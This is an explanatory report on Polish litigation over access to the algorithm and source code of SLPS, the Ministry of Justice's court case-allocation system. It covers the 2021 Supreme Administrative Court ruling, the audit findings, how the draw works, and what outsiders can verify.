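# Fundacja ePaństwo's legal fight over Poland's court case-allocation algorithm and its source code

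## What is Poland's case-allocation system, and why did people want to see inside it?

The System Losowego Przydziału Spraw (SLPS, roughly "random case-allocation system") is a computer program that picks judges for cases in Poland's ordinary courts, which hear civil, criminal, family and labour disputes. The Ministry of Justice built it and has run it since 1 January 2018. In 2017 Fundacja ePaństwo, a Polish transparency organisation, asked the ministry for the algorithm, the step-by-step procedure the program uses to pick a judge. The ministry refused, so the foundation sued, and it won in 2021. There was a separate dispute over the source code, the program text that carries out the algorithm.

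### From a queue to a draw

Before 2017, Polish courts rarely assigned cases at random. They assigned them in the order they arrived, sometimes within a smaller group of judges specialising in the subject, according to *Mysterious random judge allocation algorithm* by Sieć Obywatelska Watchdog Polska, another transparency group, which later sued over the source code. Criminal procedure was stricter. The court had to take judges in turn from a list open to the parties, and could skip a name only for illness or another important reason, which it had to state in the order scheduling the trial. If the charge carried 25 years or life in prison, the prosecutor or the defence counsel could demand that judges be drawn by lot and had the right to watch the draw.

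Parliament replaced the queue with an amendment of 12 July 2017, which took effect on 12 August. The new Article 47a of the courts act requires cases in each category to be assigned by a draw among judges, assistant judges and court officials with limited judicial powers, except for urgent cases that go to the judge on duty. Under Article 47b, the panel can then change only if it can no longer hear the case or faces a lasting obstacle to doing so, as the Constitutional Tribunal (Trybunał Konstytucyjny) explained in *The Minister of Justice's Regulation amending the Regulation* (2025).

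The act required a draw but left the method to the Minister of Justice, who rewrote the courts' rules of procedure on 28 December 2017. Under § 43 of those rules, an IT tool with a random number generator allocates cases, separately for each court register. Courts don't use it where only one judge takes a given type of case. The program was not ready for every kind of panel, and the minister postponed parts of the change three times. The draw did not cover all members of all panels until 1 February 2019.

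### Who built it, and what kind of program it is

The Supreme Audit Office's report on four court IT projects, published on gov.pl, gives the fullest account of how the system was built. The ministry's IT department started work in August 2016, a year before Article 47a existed, on the instructions of deputy minister Michał Wójcik. The first plan covered only criminal panels. A team under another deputy minister, Łukasz Piebiak, stopped work in April 2017, leaving a set of requirements for the draw and a one-page note on the main assumptions and costs. The minister formally launched the project in November 2018, ten months after the program went live.

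Programmers from two outside firms helped, Software Interactive in 2017 and Asseco Poland after June 2018. Asseco's contracts required it to hand over its source code with a description, but Software Interactive's did not. The ministry had no documentation of Software Interactive's work, only statements from the officials who had ordered and accepted it. The draft final report put the cost at about 4 million złoty, but the project manager could not verify that figure.

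SLPS is a rule-based program that does not learn from past cases. It adds up what each judge has already drawn, corrects for absences and reduced duties, and draws at random among the judges for whom a new case would add the least burden. Some reports still call it AI, including CADE's *Court of Justice of the EU faces landmark question*, which describes it as "AI-driven". This is probably partly because the Warsaw Regional Court cited the EU's AI Act when it put questions about SLPS to the EU Court of Justice in February 2025, in the Rowicz case. EU Law Radar's *Case C-159/25, Rowicz* takes the sounder view that a random number generator is "not obviously an AI system". Because a fixed procedure like this can be written out in full, the foundation's request was practical.

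### The grounds for suspicion

The obvious objection was that the executive controlled the system. The minister writes the rules of the draw, and the minister's staff wrote the program. At the time of the audit, only one specialist in the ministry could in practice access the database that recorded users' actions. SLPS was also introduced during a bitterly contested reform of the courts. In Digital Freedom Fund's *ePaństwo Foundation v. Ministry of Justice of Poland*, Krzysztof Izdebski of the foundation recalled that many judges had long wanted a technical solution for allocating cases, but not from a government that was trying to undermine their independence. Judges nicknamed the program "ziobrolotek", a lottery named after the then minister, Zbigniew Ziobro.

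The ministry replied that administrators could not interfere with the selection, that the appeal court in Gdańsk oversaw the program and that every user's operation left a record. According to Tarkowski's *Poland*, a chapter in a 2019 survey of automated decision-making, the minister promised a machine "blind like Themis". The objections show why the ministry's assurances could not settle the matter, though none of them proves that anyone rigged a draw.

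Complaints of uneven workloads have much firmer support. Tarkowski could still call the judges' accounts anecdotal, but the ministry had admitted in mid-2018 that SLPS gave some judges unequal numbers of cases, and the auditors later traced the causes. Each case that a judge draws adds to a running load. To give fewer cases to judges who work fewer days, the program multiplies the weight of a case by 252/(252 − M), where 252 is the assumed number of working days in a year and M the days of justified absence. For a judge with 42 days away, a case counts as 1.2. This arithmetic went wrong in several ways:

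- From 9 April to 25 May 2018 the program miscalculated the multiplier and understated the weight of everyone's cases by 10 to 15 per cent.
- Until 24 August 2018 it stored weights in a form that produced errors whenever a judge's share of cases changed. The ministry then fixed the program but left the faulty values in the database, and some judges got too many cases as a result.
- In October and November 2018 a case passed to a substitute judge could count as several dozen cases, or even more than a hundred. The substitute then dropped out of the draws until colleagues caught up.

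A central recalculation in February 2019 fixed some of the data but corrupted more. By July, the ministry was giving courts an Excel sheet for recalculating the loads by hand.

There is little evidence for the graver allegation that SLPS keeps drawing the same judge for politically sensitive cases. Neither Tarkowski nor the auditors document such a pattern. The Rowicz case includes a complaint that a new draw gave a disproportionate share of one judge's former cases to a single colleague, but the appeals there concern late commercial payments. Drawing the same judge repeatedly is also weak evidence of rigging unless somebody counts all the draws. If five judges have equal chances, three given cases will all go to the same judge once in 25 times, so among Poland's more than 370 courts this is likely to happen somewhere by chance. Faulty load data could also send case after case to one judge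 without anybody intending it.

The audit provides the strongest reason for wanting to see inside the system. The project was meant to ensure that cases were allocated randomly and evenly, and the Supreme Audit Office concluded that the ministry had not achieved this when the audit ended on 3 April 2020. Three of the eight planned products were incomplete. The load data still contained errors of unknown extent, and the link between SLPS and the courts' filing systems was inactive. The ministry had also switched off the reporting module, which should have shown who entered which data and when, because it produced errors and strained the system. SLPS had run for almost a year and a half before its first full security test.

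In courts with several divisions for the same kind of case, a file received a temporary number and got its permanent number only after SLPS had drawn a judge. Because the software did not link the two numbers, a clerk could manipulate the allocation by swapping covers to attach the result of one draw to another case of the same category. The auditors described this as a possibility and cited no instance of it. They criticized the data that went into the draw and the handling of the result far more than the random number generator.

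### The foundation and the access law

Fundacja ePaństwo ("e-State") is also known as Fundacja Moje Państwo ("My State") or, in English, the Moje Państwo Foundation. It promotes open public authorities and active citizenship, largely by obtaining public data and making it freely available. In 2018 it launched alGOVrithms, a project to map how public administrations in Central and Eastern Europe use automated decisions. SLPS fitted the project well, and Mileszyk and Tarkowski (2020) found in *Poland* that secrecy made even the system's characteristics and real effects hard to establish. The foundation also invoked the right to a fair trial, since the program assigns judges to cases. The Digital Freedom Fund, which supports digital-rights lawsuits in Europe, helped to pay for the case, and Izdebski hoped it would set an example for groups in other countries.

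The foundation relied on Poland's access law, the act of 6 September 2001. It opens "public information", meaning any information about public matters, to everyone, subject to limits. An authority that receives a request has four possible answers:

1. It releases the information.
2. It replies that it does not have the information.
3. It replies, in an ordinary letter, that the information is not public information, so that the act does not apply.
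4. It accepts that the information is public but withholds it on a legal ground, such as a protected secret. For this it must issue a refusal decision, a formal act that the applicant can challenge.

When an authority replies by ordinary letter, the applicant has no decision to contest. The applicant can instead file an inactivity complaint, which claims that the authority neither released the information nor issued a formal refusal. The complaint goes to the regional administrative court (WSA) and, on appeal, to the Supreme Administrative Court (NSA). Watchdog Polska filed one when the ministry wrote that the source code was not public information.

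In such a case, the judges have to decide whether the act covers the information. A ruling in the applicant's favor does not guarantee its release, because the authority must then deal with the request under the act and may still refuse it. That refusal can lead to a second lawsuit over whether the secret the authority invokes is real.

Much also depends on whether the applicant asks for the algorithm, the source code, the input data or the draw report. Suppose a court division has three judges, Anna, Bartek and Celina, with recorded loads of 10, 10 and 14, and a new case would weigh the same for each. The algorithm is the instruction to find the judges with the lowest resulting load, here Anna and Bartek, and draw one of them at random. The source code is the text that makes a computer do this, including how it rounds loads and where it gets random numbers. The input data are the loads,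 absences and allocation shares. The draw report is the record SLPS produces of this draw, with Bartek as the result.

Suppose Celina's true load is 9, so the case should have gone to her. If a clerk wrongly entered a one-off adjustment, which was one of the most common mistakes the auditors found, the algorithm and the code are both correct and only the input data can reveal the error. If the program stored the load incorrectly, as SLPS did for months in 2018, a description of the algorithm will still look correct, and finding the fault requires the code or a lot of data. The ministry's *Dokumentacja analytyczna* (2025), published on gov.pl, describes the algorithm in diagrams and shows what SLPS reads from and writes to its database, but the code remains unpublished.

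### What SLPS covers today

Until autumn 2025, SLPS drew all three members of a three-judge panel. Waldemar Żurek, who became justice minister that July, changed this with an ordinance that the Constitutional Tribunal dates 29 September and Brussels Signal dates 30 September. SLPS still draws the reporting judge, so the Brussels Signal headline, *Polish Government ends random selection of judges for court cases*, overstates the change. The court fills the other two seats under rules that its president sets and its collegium, an internal court body, reviews. Żurek said he made the change because random panels had left judges running between hearings and cases dragged on (300Polityka, 2025).

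The Association of Polish Judges, which Brussels Signal describes as allied with the previous government, replied that allies of a court president appointed by the minister would now form the majority on every panel. Żurek had replaced 25 court presidents on 15 September. Like the earlier objection to SLPS, this one is that a minister could influence which judges hear a case. Neither objection shows that anyone has done so.

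The National Council of the Judiciary, the body that recommends judges for appointment, and the President of Poland challenged the ordinance before the Constitutional Tribunal. On 12 November 2025, in case U 4/25, three judges unanimously struck down its main provisions. They held that letting the chair of a court division designate panel members contradicted Article 47a, and that giving court presidents a new power to change panels went beyond the exceptions in Article 47b. They struck down other provisions because the minister had changed them substantially after consulting the Council on a draft of 14 August.

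The government does not recognise the Tribunal, because its judges took office under the previous government. The Council maintains that the Tribunal's judgments are final and bind everyone, and it accused the minister of ignoring two earlier ones. The ministry has continued to act as if the ordinance were in force. Its amendments of 3 March and 26 June 2026 to the court rules, published in the official journal, Dziennik Ustaw, both list the 2025 ordinance among the earlier changes and leave the three-judge rule unchanged. This is good evidence of the ministry's position but only indirect evidence of what courts do.

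In November 2026, Constitutional Tribunal judge Anna Korwin-Piotrowska ordered a break in the duties of Bartłomiej Sochański, who had presided in U 4/25, naTemat.pl reported in *Korwin-Piotrowska zaskoczyła decyzją po losowaniu w TK*. On 4 December, the general assembly of the Tribunal's judges voted to assign pending cases alphabetically and declared that the Tribunal's previous practice had not followed the statute. Nasz Dziennik put the Tribunal's name in quotation marks in its headline about the vote, *„Trybunał Konstytucyjny” przegłosował uchwałę ws. alfabetycznego przydzielania spraw* (2026).

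Under the rules the ministry applies in the ordinary courts, SLPS still draws the judge in single-judge cases and the reporting judge on three-judge panels. A party who regards U 4/25 as binding can argue that the other two members of such a panel sit on it unlawfully.

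## How did the foundation win access to the algorithm?

### The request and the refusal

Fundacja ePaństwo made its request in 2017, while the ministry was still testing SLPS. The pilot began that October and, according to Eticas Foundation, a Spanish group that audits algorithms, ran in three cities. Radio Kraków reported in *We wtorek rusza system losowego przydzielania spraw sędziom* that each court would enter its judges and case numbers, central servers would run the draw once a day, and the chair of the court division would download a printout with the result. Until then, the chair or the court president had assigned cases from an alphabetical list, which the ministry said left room for manipulation. Under the new system they no longer chose the judge, but nobody in the courthouse could see how the choice was made.

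The lawsuit that followed concerned only the algorithm. The algorithm at issue was, in the Supreme Administrative Court's words, one "describing verbally or graphically 'step by step'" how SLPS gets from a newly filed case to a particular judge. Joanna Mazur, an analyst at the research centre DELab, reports in *Random Case Allocation System Algorithm as Public Information* that the court stressed that the source code was not part of the case. Accounts in which the foundation sued for the code confuse its case with Watchdog Polska's.

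The algorithm was a fairly modest request, since the ministry could supply it as text and diagrams. The source code would have been harder to hand over because Software Interactive was not contractually required to give the ministry its part.

According to Digital Freedom Fund, the ministry still refused to share anything about how it had built the system or what data the system used. The fund says the foundation went to court over this refusal to respond, which fits an inactivity complaint.

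The regional administrative court in Warsaw dismissed the claim in September 2018 because it did not accept that the algorithm was public information. Judging by what the higher court later rejected, the main argument for this view was that an algorithm is technical information about the inner workings of a tool, whereas the access law concerns public matters. This argument has some merit, since a ministry's computers have many settings that affect nobody's rights, and it would be odd to treat every one as a public matter. A defender of the refusal could add that the minister had already published the rules of the draw in a regulation.

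That defence looked weak because the ministry had by then admitted that SLPS was distributing cases unequally, and nobody could have found the program's errors by reading the regulation.

### The appeal

The foundation took the case to the Supreme Administrative Court, where it continued to argue that citizens should have access to the algorithm as public information. Its fair-trial argument concerned litigants, who do not choose their judge and so have to trust the procedure that does. They can hardly tell whether anyone followed that procedure if they are not allowed to see it.

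Outside the courtroom, the foundation campaigned by briefing journalists and members of parliament and comparing how governments in other countries were denying access to their algorithms. Digital Freedom Fund says the foundation also wanted the appeal judges to understand what can go wrong when an algorithm makes decisions that affect people's rights. In November 2019, lawyers from Europe, the US and Latin America discussed the case at the fund's workshop on litigating algorithms. Digital Freedom Fund's *Access to government algorithms in Poland* lists a grant of €2,889 for a single stage of the litigation.

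In December 2020 Article 19, an international organisation that defends freedom of expression, submitted an amicus brief in support of the foundation. Such a brief comes from an outsider to the dispute, and the court is free to ignore it. It is hard to say whether this one influenced the judgment. In the best-known passages, the court credits the foundation (the "applicant organisation") with the argument that the algorithm is more than technical information, and does not mention Article 19.

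The evidence had also shifted in the foundation's favour. When it made its request, concerns about SLPS centred mostly on what a secret program might do. By the time the court ruled, the Supreme Audit Office had reported its findings, and Mazur says the earlier concerns had become serious allegations.

### The judgment of 19 April 2021

The Supreme Administrative Court ruled for the foundation in case III OSK 836/21, more than three years after SLPS went live. It reversed the regional court's judgment and held that the algorithm is public information.

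The court first accepted that the regulation, which was already public, sets out the principles SLPS should follow and the criteria it should take into account. But it said the regulation "does not explain how the SLPS web application actually works". For example, the central provision, § 43, refers to an IT tool with a random number generator, a description that quite different programs would fit. One might draw from all the judges in a division, while another might draw only from those with the lightest loads, as SLPS does. A judge with a heavy load would have a chance of getting the next case under the first program but not under the second.

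The judges then described the SLPS algorithm as a set of commands that the system carries out, and therefore as information about the sequence of actions by which a particular judge gets a particular case. If a clerk did the same job from a paper manual, adding up each judge's load, picking out the lowest and drawing a name from an urn, few people would doubt that the manual dealt with a public matter. In the court's view, giving the job to a computer does not change this. The information is technical "due solely to technological progress", and it still concerns how a judge is appointed to a case.

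Mazur calls this approach technological neutrality, meaning that a court should look at what the information is about, whatever its format. Information can be both technical and public, so the ministry's best argument, that the algorithm was technical, was not enough.

The court also said that the procedure expressed by the algorithm matters to the public because it is "closely related to the direct situation" of people with cases before the courts. This reasoning keeps the ruling from covering every piece of government software. A ministry's spam filter, for example, also carries out a sequence of commands, but it does not decide which judge hears a case.

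Article 6(1)(3) of the access law counts information about how public authorities function, including their mode of operation, as public information. In *II SAB/Lu 183/25* (2026), the regional administrative court in Lublin summarised the reasoning of this judgment and of a 2022 judgment on SLPS. Under that reasoning, software can now replace people in public tasks to an extent far beyond ordinary technical assistance, so information about how it assigns cases to judges is information about how public authorities operate.

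### What the foundation had won

According to Mazur, the Supreme Administrative Court did not determine whether or how the ministry could make the algorithm available. Two other accounts seem to overstate the judgment. Moje Państwo Foundation's *Algorithm of the System of Random Allocation of Cases finally disclosed!* (2021) describes the ministry as "obliged to disclose the algorithm". Digital Freedom Fund reports a ruling that the minister must provide access, although it dates the ruling to July 2021 and attributes it to Poland's Supreme Court, which is a different court.

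The difference is important in law, although it turned out not to matter much in practice. The minister could still have issued a refusal decision, and the foundation would then have had to start a second lawsuit. In the European AI & Society Fund's *Interview with Magdalena Siwanowicz-Suska, Moje Państwo Foundation*, the foundation's legal director explained that it first needed a verdict that the algorithm was public information, and that this step alone took four years.

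On 22 September 2021, the foundation announced that the ministry had published a description of the algorithm in the Public Information Bulletin, the official website for such documents. The foundation did not need to sue a second time. The description contained 46 pages of text and diagrams, which closely matches the judgment's phrase "verbally or graphically".

The ministry probably had most of the material already. A copy of the document, *Algorytm losowania utworzony na podstawie dokumentacji analitycznej* (2021), is dated 30 April 2021, eleven days after the judgment. Its title translates as "draw algorithm created on the basis of the analytical documentation", which suggests that officials wrote the public version from internal papers. Although the date does not show when the document went online, it suggests that writing the description accounted for little of the four-year delay.

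The ministry has since changed its tone. In a reply to a parliamentary question, it called the algorithm open and gave the address where anyone can read it. The reply is available from the Sejm, the lower house of parliament.

### How lawyers read the ruling

Filip Geburczyk (2022) considers the court's conclusion fully justified by the purpose of Article 6(1)(3) in *Algorytm służący automatyzacji wyznaczania składów orzekających w sądach powszechnych jako informacja publiczna*, a commentary on the case in the law journal *Orzecznictwo Sądów Polskich*. He reads the judgment as a rule that when an authority automates a decision, the algorithm is information about which data the process uses, where they come from, what the parameters are and what operations it performs. In SLPS, for instance, the data include judges' absences, which court staff enter, and the operations include calculating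 each judge's load and drawing a name.

Mazur also welcomes the ruling but is less satisfied with its scope. Her main concern is democratic control. Before the judgment, citizens, judges and members of parliament could not see the algorithm, although in practice it determined how cases reached judges. She thinks the regional court overlooked this problem and the higher court recognised it, but left unclear how far the right of access extends when authorities use new technology.

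Mazur develops the point in a book chapter, *Ramy teoretyczne prawnego wymiaru zautomatyzowanego podejmowania decyzji*. Democracies adopt legal acts by a set procedure. When the minister amended the court rules in December 2017, he replaced a description of how courts assign cases with a reference to an "IT tool" and a random number generator. This moved part of a legal act into a program that nobody had to debate or publish. On this view, the foundation was trying to recover something the public had once been able to read. The argument is strong for the order in which cases reach judges, which used to follow a list, but weaker for the load calculations, many of which are new to SLPS.

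### Does the reasoning reach the source code?

The court did not rule on the source code, but much of its reasoning seems to apply there too. If the format of information does not decide whether it is public, a sequence of actions that is public as a diagram should arguably also be public as program text. The court's definition also supports this conclusion. The phrase "a set of individual commands that this System executes" describes the program at least as well as it describes the 46 pages, because a computer does not execute a diagram.

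The court was troubled that the regulation did not explain how the application works. Similarly, a description of the algorithm does not establish that the program follows it. In the spring of 2018, SLPS was understating the weight of cases, so an accurate description of the intended algorithm would have been wrong about the program that was assigning them.

Programmers also make choices that may never get into a description. Mazur's chapter quotes the legal scholar Jon Bing as saying that where a rule has more than one correct interpretation, the programmer has to pick one. Suppose a rule required SLPS to take account of justified absences but didn't mention half-days. Someone would have to decide whether half a day counts as a whole day, half a day or nothing. The answer would be in the code, but it would be in the description only if its writer had noticed the question.

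There are also reasonable arguments against requiring the source code. The court's conclusion refers to an algorithm described in words or graphics, and the court limited its reasoning to the circumstances of the case. A good description could include all four of Geburczyk's elements, so this reading of the judgment does not by itself require the code. One could also argue that the public is entitled to know how the system is supposed to work, and that auditors should check the program against the description. According to Sieć Obywatelska Watchdog Polska, the regional court in Warsaw took a similar view in the organization's own case and left oversight of such tools to professional bodies.

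That last argument fits poorly with the 2021 judgment. The court did not accept the published principles as a substitute for information about how the application works, and the code is the most exact form of that information. The court's reasoning therefore applies most clearly to the code that calculates loads, forms the draw pool and picks a name. It is less persuasive for login screens or database connections, which do not affect the choice of judge. Classifying the code as public information would also not settle whether the ministry could withhold it for security reasons.

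In March 2023, Škop, Vincze and colleagues reported in *alGOVrithms 3.0* that the ministry was still resisting release of the code. They thought releasing it would allow a better assessment of whether the draw is really random, and recommended that authorities publish both the algorithm and the code of the systems they use. Krzysztof Izdebski, who had spoken for the foundation during the lawsuit, was a co-author.

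Courts have also applied the reasoning to the data used in a draw. In the Lublin case of February 2026, a criminal defendant asked the president of the regional court in Zamość for the figures behind the choice of the judge for his appeal, including the number of days of absence, the computed cost of the case, the draw pool and the load before the draw. The Lublin court agreed that such values are in principle public information. It said they are not source code but are legally an integral part of the draw.

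The Lublin court dismissed the defendant's complaint anyway, because he wanted the figures for his own case. It held that the access law serves public oversight and that a defendant may not use it to prepare for a private dispute. This result is awkward next to the 2021 judgment, which treated the algorithm as public partly because it affects the people whose cases are before the courts. On the Lublin court's reasoning, a journalist studying how courts allocate cases might get figures that the defendant could not. The court said he could look at the draw report in the case file, but that helps him only if the report contains the figures he asked for.

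## What did the ministry publish, and what can outsiders check with it?

After the 2021 judgment, the ministry published a 46-page extract from the technical documentation for SLPS, the case-allocation program. Its numbered rules and flow diagrams show how the program assigns a newly filed case to a judge. The 2021 text covers version 1.11, and informatykzakladowy.pl hosts a copy. The ministry has issued new editions as the program changed. The latest on gov.pl, 44 pages dated 3 November 2025, covers version 1.18, which went into use on 24 June 2025.

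### How SLPS picks a judge

Draws run on a schedule. SLPS sorts the waiting cases by court division and category, and takes the cases in each category in random order. For each case it then draws a reporting judge, who has the main responsibility for it:

1. SLPS lists the judges in the division who take that category of case. It leaves out judges with an allocation share of zero, judges whose intake the court has suspended, and judges who already sit on the panel or may not hear the case. It also leaves out anyone whom a user has switched off with a slider labelled "Exclude from the draw". Judges in the middle of an absence of more than three working days normally drop out too.
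2. For each remaining judge, it reads the current load and calculates the figures that determine what the case would cost that judge.
3. It ranks the judges by current load, lowest first. The top half of the list, rounded up, forms the draw pool, which normally has no more than four places.
4. It puts the pool in random order and generates one more random number for the case. It divides that number by the size of the pool, and the remainder plus one gives the winner's position. The numbers come from a hardware generator, a device that takes its randomness from a physical process.
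5. It adds the cost of the case to the winner's load.
6. It "normalises" the loads by subtracting the lowest one from everybody's, so that the numbers don't grow forever.

The cost, W, is the product of three numbers:

W = P × N × E, where N = 252 / (252 − M) and E = 1 / (allocation share)

P is the weight of the case. N is the absence multiplier, which is capped at 4, and M usually counts the judge's working days of absence over the past year. E depends on the judge's allocation share. It is 1 for a judge who takes a full load (a share of 1) and 2 for a judge who takes half (a share of 0.5). People also use E for the share itself, as the defendant in the Lublin case did.

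Here is an example with six judges and a case of weight 1. All the figures are invented.

| Judge | Load before | Share | M | Cost W | Chance | Load after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dorota | 0.00 | 1 | 42 | 1.20 | 1/3 | 0.80 |
| Emil | 0.40 | 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 1/3 | 0.00 |
| Filip | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0 | 2.00 | 1/3 | 0.35 |
| Grażyna | 1.10 | 1 | 21 | 1.09 | 0 | 0.70 |
| Hubert | 1.60 | 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.20 |
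| Irena | 2.30 | 0.5 | 42 | 2.40 | 0 | 1.90 |

Half of six is three, so the pool is Dorota, Emil and Filip. Suppose the random order is Filip, Dorota, Emil and the number for the case is 7,417. Dividing 7,417 by three leaves a remainder of 1, so the judge in second position, Dorota, gets the case. Her load rises to 1.20. The lowest load is now Emil's 0.40, and SLPS subtracts it from all six judges' loads. In the next draw, Grażyna takes Dorota's place in the pool.

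SLPS ranks judges by their current load and adds the load of the new case only after assigning it. The 2021 edition is easy to misread on this point because it ranked judges by the "cost of assigning the case", which a separate rule defined as the judge's current load. If SLPS ranked judges by the load they would have after taking the case, Grażyna (2.19) would be in the pool instead of Filip (2.75).

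### In what sense is the result random?

In a plain lottery each of the six judges would have a one-in-six chance of getting the case, but under SLPS three of them have a one-in-three chance and the others have none. In a division with twenty available judges, the usual pool has four places, so sixteen judges cannot get the next case. SLPS is best understood as a balancing procedure that ends with a small lottery. Over many cases the balancing gives everyone a turn, but anybody who can see the judges' loads can rule out half the division or more before a draw.

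In theory, that person could time a filing to keep an unwelcome judge out of the pool. This would be hard to do reliably, since other cases in the same category may be assigned first and change the judges' workloads.

The balancing can also give one judge a run of cases as an ordinary result of the rules. Suppose Irena takes three months' leave without a formal suspension of her intake. SLPS keeps subtracting from her load while she receives no cases, so she may come back with a load below zero. She then stays at or near the top of the list until she catches up. In a division of six, she has a one-in-three chance of getting each case during that time, which is twice an even share. In a division of twenty, she would get about a quarter of the cases, or five times an even share. Her absence multiplier makes each case count for more, so she catches up sooner.

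Some settings change the odds directly. The edition for version 1.12 on gov.pl, in use from 17 September 2021, introduced an option called "building a caseload". If a judge with this option is first or second on the list, SLPS enters that judge three times in a pool of four. If Emil had the option, his chance would be 75 per cent and Dorota's 25 per cent, and Filip would not be in the pool. A separate rule puts judges on secondment under Article 77 § 9 of the courts act at the top of the list, whatever their load. They draw a set number of cases, which do not add to their load.

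By version 1.17, which the ministry introduced on 24 June 2024, SLPS had also changed how it treats suspended judges. According to the edition on gov.pl, it leaves them out of both the draw and the subtraction, so they don't return to a backlog of cases. Earlier versions ignored the absence multiplier when a case went back for a new draw, but version 1.17 applies it. Version 1.18 extended normalisation to cases that a judge receives as a substitute, outside the draw.

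The ministry's description of the algorithm is unclear about how cases are assigned in divisions with only two available judges. The pool holds half the available judges, so in these divisions it has one place. The 2021 edition adds a duplicate entry for the judge with the lower load but does not enlarge the pool. Taken literally, this means that the less loaded judge always gets the case and nothing is random. That was probably not the intention, since a duplicate has no effect in a pool of one. The edition for version 1.17 adds that the pool grows by the number of duplicates. On the most natural reading, the less loaded judge then has a two-in-three chance of getting the case, or more if that judge also has a much larger allocation share. It is unclear whether the ministry changed the program at that point or only corrected the description.

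In the procedure for version 1.18, SLPS draws only the reporting judge of a three-judge panel, although 300Polityka quoted Żurek as saying that it drew entire panels. SLPS then assigns whichever of that judge's standing groups of three has the fewest cases. If two groups are equal, it assigns the lower-numbered one. Any other element of chance would have to come from the way the court formed the groups.

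### What the foundation's engineer made of it

The Moje Państwo Foundation asked Jan Żankowski, one of its engineers, to assess the 2021 document. He concluded that it was good enough for a programmer to understand the process and reproduce it in a program. He said it lacked diagrams of the database tables and an explanation of some parameters, such as "HolidaysFrom". His conclusion seems right for the ordinary draw, but the programmer would have had to guess how to handle a division with two judges.

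Żankowski did not think the document was enough for the public to trust the draws. He also wanted the input data, such as the list of judges and their allocation shares, and the source of randomness to be public. He suggested a source that the ministry doesn't control, such as the day's lottery results or share prices. He argued that without this information, people would have reasonable doubts even if the ministry published the source code.

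One of his worries was that the program on the ministry's computer might differ slightly from the published one. Reading the code cannot rule this out, because the reader cannot see the machine that runs it. Some settings are also outside the code. "HolidaysFrom", a value in a configuration file, limits how far back SLPS counts absences. If somebody set it to yesterday's date, almost every absence would disappear from the calculation. The same file sets the maximum pool size. If somebody changed that from four to one, each case would normally go to the judge with the lowest load.

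He also worried that someone might repeat a draw until the desired result came up. In the example, a person who wanted Emil would succeed within five attempts about 87 per cent of the time, even though the program worked correctly on every attempt. SLPS stores the random numbers, so an outsider who had them could confirm that the last one led to Emil, but could not see any deleted attempts. Using a published lottery result instead would solve the problem because each lottery is drawn only once.

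If the ministry published the judges' loads each afternoon, along with a rule for turning that evening's lottery numbers into a position in the pool, anyone could repeat the draw. If the official result differed, something would be wrong, whichever program the ministry had run. The ministry would have to finalize the loads before the lottery, since someone who already knew the winning numbers could otherwise adjust the list to suit them. The loads alone would be enough to check the pool in an ordinary draw, so the ministry wouldn't need to publish all the input data for that check. Privacy is a reasonable objection to publishing all of it, because judges' days of absence can hint at illness.

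The "Exclude from the draw" slider would remain a weak point even then. Żankowski asked who controls it and under what rules. The rule in the current edition describes only the slider's place in the menu and its effect. In the example, switching off Dorota and Emil leaves four judges and a pool of two, Filip and Grażyna. Grażyna's chance rises from zero to one half, and a fair draw would not reveal the change. Switching off everyone except one judge would decide the result. SLPS records for each draw whether the slider had excluded a judge. An outsider with those records could look for judges who were excluded just before a sensitive case and restored afterwards, but would still have to find out why.

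Żankowski described what could happen and cited no case where it had. His list is still a useful guide to what outsiders need, which is mostly data about draws.

### The search for draw data

The foundation had already sued for such data in a second case, seeking a report from the ministry on all the draws SLPS had made so far. That case was pending before the Supreme Administrative Court when the foundation announced the algorithm's publication in September 2021. No outcome could be found in public sources.

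The ministry has since published much of this material, whether or not because of the lawsuit. In its reply to the Sejm, it said that anyone can verify a draw with a search tool on its website, mainly by entering the case number. It also publishes a guide to reading the full draw report. Collective draw reports have been available on the government's open data site since October 2024.

The full report lets outsiders check only part of a draw. According to the 2021 edition, it shows the candidates' loads before the draw, so a reader can check whether the judges with the lowest loads were in the pool and whether the pool was the right size. The report doesn't show whether those loads were correct, and the state auditors had found many errors in them. To check a load, an outsider would need the history of that judge's cases, absences and manual adjustments.

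Collective reports allow a different test if they identify the judges in each pool. If a judge has been in 900 pools of three, chance alone should give that judge about 300 cases. A total below 272 or above 328 would occur only about one time in twenty. A total of 360 would need an explanation, though it could be an innocent one, such as the caseload-building option. This test can detect a steady bias but not a single manipulated draw.

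The published editions also don't go back to the start of SLPS. The earliest covers version 1.11, but the system began running in January 2018 and made some of its worst errors that year. Someone who has the data for an early draw therefore cannot assume that the published rules applied to it.

### A defendant asks about his own draw

The defendant in the Lublin case, which the Wojewódzki Sąd Administracyjny w Lublinie decided on 3 February 2026, also wanted draw data. He asked for the figures behind the choice of his judge, and asked which secretariat employee and local administrator had operated the system. The president of the regional court in Zamość replied within two days, in an ordinary letter, that this was not public information.

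The defendant argued in court that the draw was not "his own case" because he had taken no part in it. The judges replied that he had asked only about his own case number and would use the figures only for his private litigation strategy. In their view, releasing the data would serve the public interest only if it improved how the state works or public oversight of the courts. They feared that courts would otherwise have to answer private queries from the parties, who can already read the case file and ask for a judge's removal.

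The concern about workload is reasonable, and so is the point that criminal procedure gives defendants their own route to information. But the legal result is strange, because the court had accepted that such figures are public information in principle. It held that in this request they were not public information at all, rather than public information that the authority could withhold, so an ordinary letter was enough.

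The ruling may matter less in practice than it seems. If the ministry's search tool covers the draw, the defendant can enter his case number like anybody else and may find most of the figures, though probably not the operators' identities. A bigger obstacle is that he could not be sure which formulas SLPS had used. His appeal has a 2019 case number, so the draw probably took place about two years before the first published edition.

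The first draw does not always decide who hears a case, because a court's collegium can release a judge from it. SLPS then treats the case as needing another draw. An outsider looking for suspicious repeat draws has to separate them from these lawful ones. The Polish Supreme Administrative Court's *III OSK 1522/23* (2024) concerned a judge's request to be released from a criminal case, which the collegium had granted the same day, and not draw data. The court held that the collegium's resolution is public information but that the judge's request is an internal working document. An outsider can therefore confirm that the collegium released the judge, but has no right under the access law to read the reasons given in the request.

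## Must the source code be released too?

Watchdog Polska, not Fundacja ePaństwo, brought the known lawsuit over the SLPS source code. In its activity report for 2022, Watchdog Polska says it asked the ministry for the code on 30 October 2017, five weeks before the foundation asked for the algorithm. It lost in 2018 and won in 2022, but the ministry refused again and the code is still unpublished.

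### The 2018 judgment

The ministry first replied that the code was not public information. It later added that a programmer with the code could learn the system's detailed structure and copy or modify it, and that software developers keep their code confidential to protect its security and integrity. On 11 December 2018, in case II SAB/Wa 502/18, the regional administrative court in Warsaw agreed and dismissed Watchdog Polska's inactivity complaint.

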